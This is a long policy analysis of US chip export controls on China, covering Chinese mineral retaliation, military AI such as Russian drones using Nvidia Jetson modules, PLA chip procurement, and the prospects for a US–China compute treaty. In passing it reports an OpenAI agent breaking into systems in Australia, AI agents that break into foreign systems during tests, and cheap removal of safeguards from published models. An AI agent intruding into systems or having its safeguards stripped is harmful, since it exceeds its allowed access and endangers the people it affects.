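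Some of this gap would have existed without the controls. American developers were already ahead when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only weeks after the first rule, and Chinese companies kept using chips they had bought earlier. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

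As a rough calculation, suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and developers everywhere use equally good methods. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then match the leader's model about 17 months later (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years). A seven-month lag would correspond to about two-fifths of the leader's compute. The lag alone isn't enough to tell whether Chinese developers had a smaller shortage of compute than the controls were meant to create, or made up for a larger one with better methods or by training on the answers of American models.

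### China's retaliation

In December 2024, the day after Biden's new chip rules came out, China responded directly by generally banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in chips, satellites and weapons.

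Later Chinese measures had more than one cause. Beijing restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 as the tariff war escalated, so that move can't be blamed on the chip controls. It widened the restrictions in October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule came into force. Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the mineral ban for a year.

The Soviet Union tried a similar reply to the Western embargo in 1949, when it cut exports of manganese, which American steelmakers needed. The steelmakers found other suppliers. China's hold on its minerals is stronger, and its restrictions helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

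After the remote-access rule appeared, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still has general licensing requirements and still bans sales to the American military.

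That military ban is an awkward comparison for anyone who calls the chip controls arms control, because it also denies a rival's armed forces something they need. The Chinese trade scholar Zhou Mi, quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), says that such controls protect national security and help to prevent instability, though few people in Washington would describe them that way.

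### Time and leverage, or self-reliance and distrust

Supporters of denial think that a lead of even a year or two is worth having if AI is improving quickly. A lead could also make restraint easier, since a developer that isn't about to be overtaken can spend longer on safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The controls also give Washington something to trade. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was very important for China.

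The United States has had mixed results using chip controls as leverage, however. It suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce over minerals and tariffs and allowed H200 sales to China for a fee, but it has not yet traded a chip concession for a limit on Chinese AI. The Shenzhen understanding on human control came three days after the remote-access rule, but China gave up little in that understanding.

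Huang makes the main commercial argument against denying China chips, which is that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. If he is right, the controls reduce the leverage they depend on. Once Chinese developers train on Huawei's chips and software, a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips will have little effect, and inspectors counting Chinese chips could no longer start from American sales records.

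Chinese officials say the controls also damage trust. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion" that went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, and Xi met Trump at the airport with a hug the day after the ministry's complaint. But they could still make China refuse a limit on compute, because Beijing might see inspections of its data centres as a way of enforcing the embargo.

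The reversals of 2025 and 2026 weakened both arguments for denying China chips. A Chinese company that sees Washington ban a chip in April and allow it in July has good reason to buy Huawei's next time, and it gets the American chips in the meantime.

### What would settle the argument

If the rule cuts off most remote access after the 17 February 2027 deadline and Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, the controls probably do buy time. If the gap stays the same, either compute matters less than Washington thinks or the chips are still reaching Chinese developers. Records from Southeast Asia could help show which explanation is right. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

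If DeepSeek's V5 appears on time and matches models trained on Nvidia's chips, China will need American chips less than supporters of denial assume. But that would not prove that the controls had made China more self-reliant. The best evidence would come from Chinese companies that could legally buy chips from either Nvidia or Huawei and were under no pressure from Beijing. If they kept choosing Nvidia's, it would be reasonable to conclude that the bans, rather than the quality of Chinese chips, had created much of Huawei's market. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 make that free choice unlikely.

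Evidence about leverage may come sooner, because Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in December and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If Beijing offered to limit its own training runs in return for chips, that would be the first good sign that denying China chips could lead to arms control.

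## Would controlling chips restrain military AI, or military rules calm the race?

American officials defend the chip controls partly as a way to restrain China's military, and one might also expect a mutual limit on training to calm military rivalry. Whether either would work depends on how much compute military AI needs. Most systems now in use need very little, but a few that could threaten nuclear forces may need a lot.

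### Weapons that carry a $249 computer

The Russian V2U attack drone can search for and choose targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone uses a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module intended for robots and cameras. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249, less than a hundredth of an H100's price.

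Such a module is slow compared with a data-centre chip but fast enough for a drone. An image-recognition model that took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to examine one picture, or 3 trillion operations a second at 30 pictures a second. The Orin NX, one version of the module, can do up to 157 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Volný's *Ukrajinská rozvědka*. That gives it a TPP of at most about 1,260, roughly a quarter of the 4,800 at which US rules require a licence for a data-centre chip.

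Navigating without satellite signals doesn't take much computing power either. United24 Media reports that the V2U compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did something similar in the 1980s with far weaker computers.

In 2026 Ukrainian investigators found Jetson modules in more weapons. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) identifies the drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July as a Molniya with a Jetson Orin on board. In August Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) described the same kind of module in a new air-launched cruise missile, and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. By late November the modules had turned up in several types of strike weapon, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules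 Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). These findings come from one side in a war, but Nvidia didn't deny that the computers in the drones were its products. It said that it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track resales, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*

A ceiling on frontier training would not affect any of these weapons. Governments could require licences for small modules too, but factories use the same modules to find faulty vehicle gearboxes. Officials would also have to track millions of cheap parts through resale markets.

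Engineering has been the bigger obstacle for drone makers. Russia and Ukraine both struggled to field drones with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and turned instead to drones steered through optical fibre, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. In one video, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A larger training run would probably not have fixed that fault. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies are developing recognition and navigation software as separate packages that fit many kinds of drone. One good program could therefore spread quickly.

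### Fusion, planning and cyber operations

Sensor fusion combines radar, video and other signals into one picture. When the data come from many places, this usually happens on servers. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found fusion algorithms, tools to improve sensors and decision aids among thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024.

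In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research that apparently concerned how objects look to radar and infrared sensors. It planned to use two openly released language models that companies had already trained, one from DeepSeek with 70 billion weights and one from Alibaba's Qwen family with 32 billion, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. At two bytes per weight, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two H100s, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 500 years on all 16.

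Planning aids work in the same way. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek, and that a request in May named four Chinese model families that had to run on a network with no internet access. These aids depend on leading developers more than drones do, because a better language model usually gives better summaries and plans. A limit on new training runs would delay the next generation of aids but leave current ones in service.

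Cyber operations vary most in what they need. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that in January 2024 a Chinese cyber unit asked for servers to run hashcat, a program that finds passwords by making enormous numbers of guesses. Hashcat involves no trained model, so a training limit would not cover it, although a unit with fewer chips could make fewer guesses. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a practice network on which DeepSeek and other models would help with "intelligent attack". Two committees of the US House of Representatives cited a similar notice in November 2026, but they did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security firm CrowdStrike described in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese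 AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### What the Chinese armed forces buy

WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named a particular chip. Nvidia's A100, which the US barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 of them, and the H100 in 58. The buyers included cyber, missile and air force units. The records also show failed tenders, shortages and suppliers that were little more than shell companies, so the controls made buying the chips harder but did not stop it.

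A tender does not prove that anyone delivered the chips. The Decoder reports that Reuters found 35 patent filings that mention restricted Nvidia hardware, but according to IBTimes UK, Reuters couldn't tell whether the institutions had acquired it before the controls. Jensen Huang says the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and many tenders do ask for Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, acknowledge that they can't judge from public documents how many American chips the PLA uses.

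Many of the documented orders are small. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often hidden in large orders for other goods. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 2,500 times that number. The largest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 servers at the military's National University of Defense Technology. If all of it had been spent on chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 1,800, which would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The PLA has also paid a Chinese company for time on its chips, an arrangement that involves no shipment for customs officers to stop.

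Cutting off 95% of China's chip supply could badly hurt a company building a frontier model, but a military laboratory that needs 16 chips could still find them. Chip controls are more likely to affect the PLA through its suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* finds that nearly three-quarters of 338 organisations supplying AI to the PLA report no state ownership. DeepSeek appeared in a dozen tenders that Reuters saw in 2025, and Qwen in only one, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

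McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's leading developers would eventually slow the PLA too. That is plausible for planning aids and some cyber work, but much less so for drones. The effect would take longest to appear where officers are content with older models.

### Why a published model escapes later limits

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives every user a complete copy. Users can run it offline, remove its safeguards and train it further on military data. Their copies will still work if governments later limit training runs.

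Extra training also takes little compute. Training uses roughly six FLOP for each weight and each token, a word or piece of a word. To train a model of 70 billion weights on a billion tokens, about as much text as 7,500 books, takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The laboratory's 16 H100s could do this in about 18 hours. It would take about four-millionths of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so no threshold meant for frontier developers would cover it.

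Published models are already too widespread to recall. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that users can rename a model or build it into another product without saying where it came from. It also says that removing the safeguards from a published model by the Chinese developer Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

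The same report says that in September 2026 an American developer found that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The two committees' Republican chairmen want stronger restrictions on Chinese models, and the comparison came from an American competitor. But the US government's standards institute, NIST, also identified the model as the most cyber-capable published so far. A training limit adopted now could stop models from getting much better, but it couldn't remove one that has already been published.

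Some capability also leaks from models with unpublished weights. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to fit a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations at sea. The smaller models gain only some of the stronger model's abilities, but those may be enough for a drone.

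Beijing has become more cautious about publishing AI models. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and the commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or military targets. These steps would make it harder for hackers and foreign armed forces to get the newest Chinese models, but the PLA could still get them directly from the companies.

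### Dangers that may need frontier models

Chip controls could matter more for capabilities that might upset the nuclear balance, because some of these may need better models than anyone has published, or thousands of copies running together.

A large cyber campaign could require both a highly trained model and many chips to run it. If each copy of a large model needs 32 chips, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate, 3,000 copies searching a rival's networks would occupy 96,000 chips, nearly as many as a cluster would need to do 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A training limit would restrict how skilled each copy was, and monitors watching large clusters might notice the campaign. Neither measure would stop a small team that already had a capable model and knew where to look. Attackers would also need a way into networks that armed forces keep separate from the internet.

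Wide-area tracking seems to depend less on frontier AI. The PLA is testing AI to track ships and find targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder. Satellite images of a million square kilometres, at half a metre per pixel, would contain 4 trillion pixels, or about ten million pictures of 640 by 640 pixels. Searching them at 10¹¹ FLOP each would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 40 minutes. An attacker looking for mobile missile launchers would run short of satellites long before it ran short of chips. Language models might help to combine the pictures with radio intercepts and other reports, but how much they would add is unknown.

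Automated weapons research is the strongest case for controlling chips and frontier developers. The 10,000 artificial researchers that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would use 320,000 chips, at 32 each, and no published model can yet do that work. A rule against using a weapon could not prevent this research, because scientists could invent and test the weapon for years without breaking it. However, a training limit would not cover every kind of computerised weapons research. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese units that simulate nuclear explosions are among those seeking Nvidia chips, and such simulations are physics calculations that need no frontier model.

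### Would rules on weapons slow the developers?

Limits on military use would not change AI developers' main motives. They compete for customers, investors and scientific prestige, and armed forces are only some of their customers. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, but the company kept releasing stronger models and led Artificial Analysis's index in September. A ban on some autonomous weapons seems unlikely to slow the industry more than the blacklisting slowed Anthropic.

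Governments would also keep their reasons to race. A promise that people will decide on nuclear launches does not help Beijing judge whether an American company is close to superintelligence.

Agreements on weapons might still help by giving officials channels and habits they could use later in talks about developers. Earlier arms control offers some support for this. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, the Soviet Union, the United States and most European countries agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. A follow-up agreement in Stockholm in 1986 let them inspect one another's exercises, and the Soviet Union accepted such inspections on its own territory for the first time. A year later it agreed to the far more intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, might have accepted them without Stockholm.

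Rules on how forces behave can last without slowing an arms race. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships stopped some of their most dangerous harassment, and their navies kept meeting to discuss complaints even after relations soured at the end of the 1970s. But both countries kept building ships. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space opened the way to further agreements, but both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground.

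The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas and germs in war, is the best example of a ban on use leading to limits on the weapons themselves. Governments banned biological weapons altogether in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, and both treaties cite the protocol. But that took 47 and 68 years, far more time than anyone expects to have for restraining the AI race. By then most armed forces had also decided they could do without these weapons, and no government has decided that about advanced AI.

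The short record on AI is discouraging. About two weeks after the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, Washington tightened its chip controls and China retaliated. The pledge survived, but it didn't ease the competition over compute.

Cyber operations may offer a better route from rules on military use to limits on developers. A rule against AI attacks on nuclear command systems would lead officials to ask which models could carry out such attacks. Anthropic already restricts its most cyber-capable models, and Beijing has proposed restrictions of its own, so both countries have some experience testing for this ability. If their officials compared test methods, they would be discussing what developers build as well as what armed forces do. Neither government has said it wants such discussions.

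### Where each control reaches

In the table, a control "reaches" a danger if it would greatly reduce that danger, provided states complied. The middle column assumes that frontier training is limited and large clusters are monitored.

| Danger | Control of chips and frontier developers | Rules on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and missiles that choose their own targets | Misses: cheap modules are enough | Reaches |
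| Unintended clashes between automated forces | Misses | Reaches |
| Software that orders a nuclear launch | Misses: simple software could do it | Reaches |
| Commanders who trust planning aids too much | Partly reaches: future models only | Partly reaches: a person must decide but may still defer to the software |
| Tracking of hidden nuclear forces | Partly reaches: only if it needs frontier models | Misses: tracking is not an attack |
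| Cyberattacks with published models | Misses | Partly reaches: states but not criminals |
| Large cyber campaigns with new frontier models | Reaches | Partly reaches: states could ban some targets |
| Automated weapons research | Reaches | Misses |
| A rush to superintelligence with too few precautions | Reaches | Misses |
| AI agents that break into foreign systems during tests | Partly reaches: developers must also contain them | Misses: no armed force is involved |

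## Can the United States and China agree on limits while their chip holdings are so unequal?

Any limit on chips and frontier training would depend mainly on the United States and China, which together hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's AI compute. The American share is about five times the Chinese one, so limits that one government considers fair are likely to seem dangerous or humiliating to the other.

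### How much compute each country has

China publishes a national total for its computing power, but the United States doesn't, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Researchers estimate both countries' holdings from company accounts, chip shipments and smuggling cases. They usually give the result in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100.

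Estimates of American and Chinese chip holdings differ mainly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of large known clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to include both. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) collects two more recent estimates, from Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress.

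| Estimate | Date | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | Large clusters | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips by owner | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | Early 2026 | Chips owned, smuggled or rented | Not estimated | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of 20 million |
| Heffernan, citing Epoch AI | September 2026 | All AI chips | Nearly 75% | Just over 14% |
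| Heffernan, citing the Institute for Progress | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Chips owned, smuggled or rented | Not given | 4.6 million H100-equivalents |

The Chinese numbers are much less certain than the American ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Chinese companies held another 1.16 million openly, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Together with the middle estimate for smuggling, that makes about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. Most of the remaining chips in ChinaTalk's figure are rented.

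ChinaTalk checked its count by estimating how many chips China's AI services would need. It arrived at about 558,000 busy chips, then scaled this up to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the whole stock is working at any moment. If the true share is 10%, the total doubles to 5.6 million, so the close match between the two methods is weaker evidence for the count than it looks.

A Chinese government research centre put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If the centre counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals about 2.6 million H100s, which is close to the private estimates. But the centre reports growth of 146% in a year, while the research company IDC and the server maker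 Inspur project 87.9% for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The two totals are nearly the same, so the sources must have started from different counts.

The gap is much smaller in buildings and electricity than in chips. China has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity against 56 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), and Chinese developers have begun or announced another 50. They also finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. But China is short of good chips to put in these data centres, and its own factories will not fix that soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough fast memory. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three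 to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030.

National totals can also be misleading, because no country trains a model with all its chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. The group argues that China could catch up by putting most of its compute into one national project. Beijing could order this more easily than Washington could.

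### Eighty units against twenty

Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute and China has 20. If each unit is 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, it equals 200,000 H100s.

A freeze would fix the holdings at 80 and 20, a ratio of 4 to 1, and China would lose any hope of catching up. It might still do better than in an open race. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that the largest American technology companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. If the next 100 units followed that spending, the United States would get 88 and China 12, and the ratio would widen to more than 5 to 1. Beijing would accept this argument only if it expected the trend to last, and it is investing heavily in domestic chips to end it.

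If each country were limited to 20 units, American companies would have to scrap or seal 60 units, while China would give up only future growth. Those 60 units are 12 million H100s, which would cost $360 billion at $30,000 each. If both countries halved their holdings, the United States would have 40 units and China 10, and the ratio would stay the same.

A cap on the size of any single training run is in principle the most even-handed of these options, since neither country could train a model above it. But the leader would keep 80 units for everything else. At 32 chips per copy, it could run 500,000 copies of a large model, while the follower could run 125,000.

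The leader could also complete a forbidden training run much sooner. Suppose a cap forbids runs of 10²⁸ FLOP, and a country breaks it with half its chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The leader would need about 36 days and the follower about 145. Suppose also that inspectors noticed after 30 days and the other country immediately began its own run. If the follower had cheated, the leader would finish on day 66, when the follower's run was less than half done. If the leader had cheated, it would finish on day 36 and the follower on day 175. The leader could therefore enforce the cap by threatening to race, while the follower would depend on the leader's good faith. These estimates assume that both countries have equally good methods and can link millions of chips for one run, which nobody has yet done.

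### When a bargain is possible

Unequal strength alone doesn't rule out a deal. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon analysed why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, and his reasoning also applies to an AI race.

Suppose the United States puts its own chance of winning the race at *a*, China puts its own at *b*, and both think the race will end in a shared disaster with probability *r*. If the winner takes all the gains, racing is worth *a*(1 − *r*) of those gains to the United States and *b*(1 − *r*) to China. A deal has to offer each at least as much, so one is possible only if

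(*a* + *b*)(1 − *r*) ≤ 1.

With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.2, the United States would want at least 64% of the gains and China at least 16%. Both would therefore prefer any division that gave the United States between 64% and 84% to racing. The United States would accept equal shares only if it put the chance of disaster at 37.5% or more.

Optimism can leave no deal that both sides would accept. If China expected Huawei to improve quickly and put its own chance of winning at 50%, it would want at least 40% of the gains. The two governments' demands would then total 104%, which no deal could meet. If both governments thought the risk of disaster was zero, any overconfidence on either side would prevent agreement. How much danger they believe they share may therefore matter more than the exact ratio of their chips, although that ratio determines the terms of a deal.

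The governments would also have to trust each other to keep the bargain after the balance changed. If the United States let China catch up, it would have no assurance that China would still honour limits it had accepted when weaker. China, if it stopped building, would risk the United States one day leaving the agreement and using its larger stock. Fearon called this a commitment problem. It is especially awkward here because chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, and each one would strengthen China's position in the next negotiation.

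The parties would also need a rule for counting chips. The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships each navy could keep. A chip treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts as Chinese if it is in Malaysia, belongs to a Malaysian company and trains a Chinese model. The Institute for Progress's forecast includes about a million H100-equivalents of this kind, more than a fifth of China's total. It also includes about a million smuggled ones, which Beijing could not declare without admitting that Chinese buyers had evaded American controls.

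### Battleships, atomic bombs and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best evidence that a weaker power will sometimes accept a lower limit than its rivals. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's admirals had wanted 70% of the American figure, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that its delegates could accept 60%.

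Japan accepted because an arms race would have been worse. Its navy already took nearly a third of the national budget, and Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, didn't believe that Japan could outbuild a country with far more industry. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it easier for a smaller Japanese fleet to defend its home waters. The United States also scrapped much of a building programme that would have put it well ahead.

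The ratio lasted 14 years. Many Japanese officers resented it as a mark of inferiority, and after the government accepted further limits in London in 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. It walked out of new talks in January 1936, when the other powers refused to let it have an equal fleet, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

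A ratio of 4 to 1 would be much harder to accept than 5 to 3. Washington would also have to find something like the promise about the Pacific bases, which reduced the danger to Japan without giving it more ships.

The Baruch Plan failed under a far greater imbalance. In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and nobody else had any. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then hold talks on control.

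Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States kept a monopoly on weapons and knowledge. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he may not have intended to accept any plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The missile agreements came later, when the two sides were nearer to parity. When the United States proposed its freeze in 1964, it had more than 800 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 200, the same 4 to 1 ratio as in the example. Moscow dismissed the proposal as inspection without disarmament. By the time talks opened in November 1969, each had roughly 1,050. The interim agreement of 1972 let the Soviet Union have more land-based launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers. Congress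 then insisted on equal numbers in any future treaty, and the 1979 agreement set the same ceiling for both, although the Senate never ratified it.

Better satellites and easily recognised missile silos also helped make the 1972 agreement possible, so parity was not the only cause. Still, the Soviet Union signed a freeze once doing so would no longer lock in its disadvantage. China takes a similar position on nuclear weapons today, declining to join talks until the United States and Russia have cut their much larger arsenals.

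### Draft treaties and trades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the fullest draft of a compute treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to move them into declared sites under inspection. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would make a fixed ceiling obsolete.

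The ceiling is low enough to have caught DeepSeek's V3, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on its developer's figure for chip-hours. To deal with breakout, the draft goes further than a cap on training runs and puts nearly all large clusters under inspection. Its chief weakness as a bargain is that it treats two unequal countries alike. American officials would object that it surrenders the lead they say protects them, and Chinese officials that it bans new models while leaving American companies running the strongest existing ones, in larger numbers. Neither government has taken up the draft. Governments that shared the institute's fear of losing control would find these objections minor, since in the formula above a high *r* makes almost any deal worth having.

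Other proposals would offer chips in exchange for restraint. In his 2024 essay "Chips for Peace", the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers reactors to countries that give up the bomb. Under a similar deal with China, Washington might license 20 more units of chips for data centres that admitted inspectors. The United States would then hold 80 units and China 40, half of them under observation. China would get more compute, and Washington could see how Chinese developers use it.

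American opponents of such sales fear that China would keep the hardware after expelling the inspectors. The Institute for Progress argued against selling H200s because they would let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers about as good as the top American ones, at a cost premium of roughly 50%. China could install the chips quickly because it has so much data-centre capacity under construction. Anthropic instead wants to close loopholes in the controls, and thinks that doing so could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with Chinese developers and would profit from that lead.

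Beijing would have its own objections to a chip that reports its location to an American company. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door. China also has recent evidence that relying on overseas compute leaves its developers vulnerable. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a person familiar with the developer Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

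Renting chips to China would suit Washington better than selling them. The chips would stay in a third country, where their owner could cut off a customer that broke the rules, and they would not add to the stock China could use if it abandoned the agreement. But China would be committing to lasting restraint in exchange for access that Washington could quickly end, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 has shown that Washington might do so.

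### What Washington and Beijing say

The two governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI but have not agreed to limit it. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which calls the subject super intelligence, and the Chinese one, which calls it AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

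The channel could matter if an agent from one country's laboratory broke into the other country's systems, much as an OpenAI agent broke into systems in Australia. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Describing American aims in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Shenzhen meeting later in November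 produced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government announced a limit on chips or training runs.

Both governments have treated calls for a slowdown as a trick by the other side. When Dario Amodei proposed in September that the industry pace itself, Trump called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. They had some grounds for this, because Amodei also wrote that China must not become the dominant AI power. The tone has since softened, and Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against the misuse of AI, but this falls far short of accepting limits.

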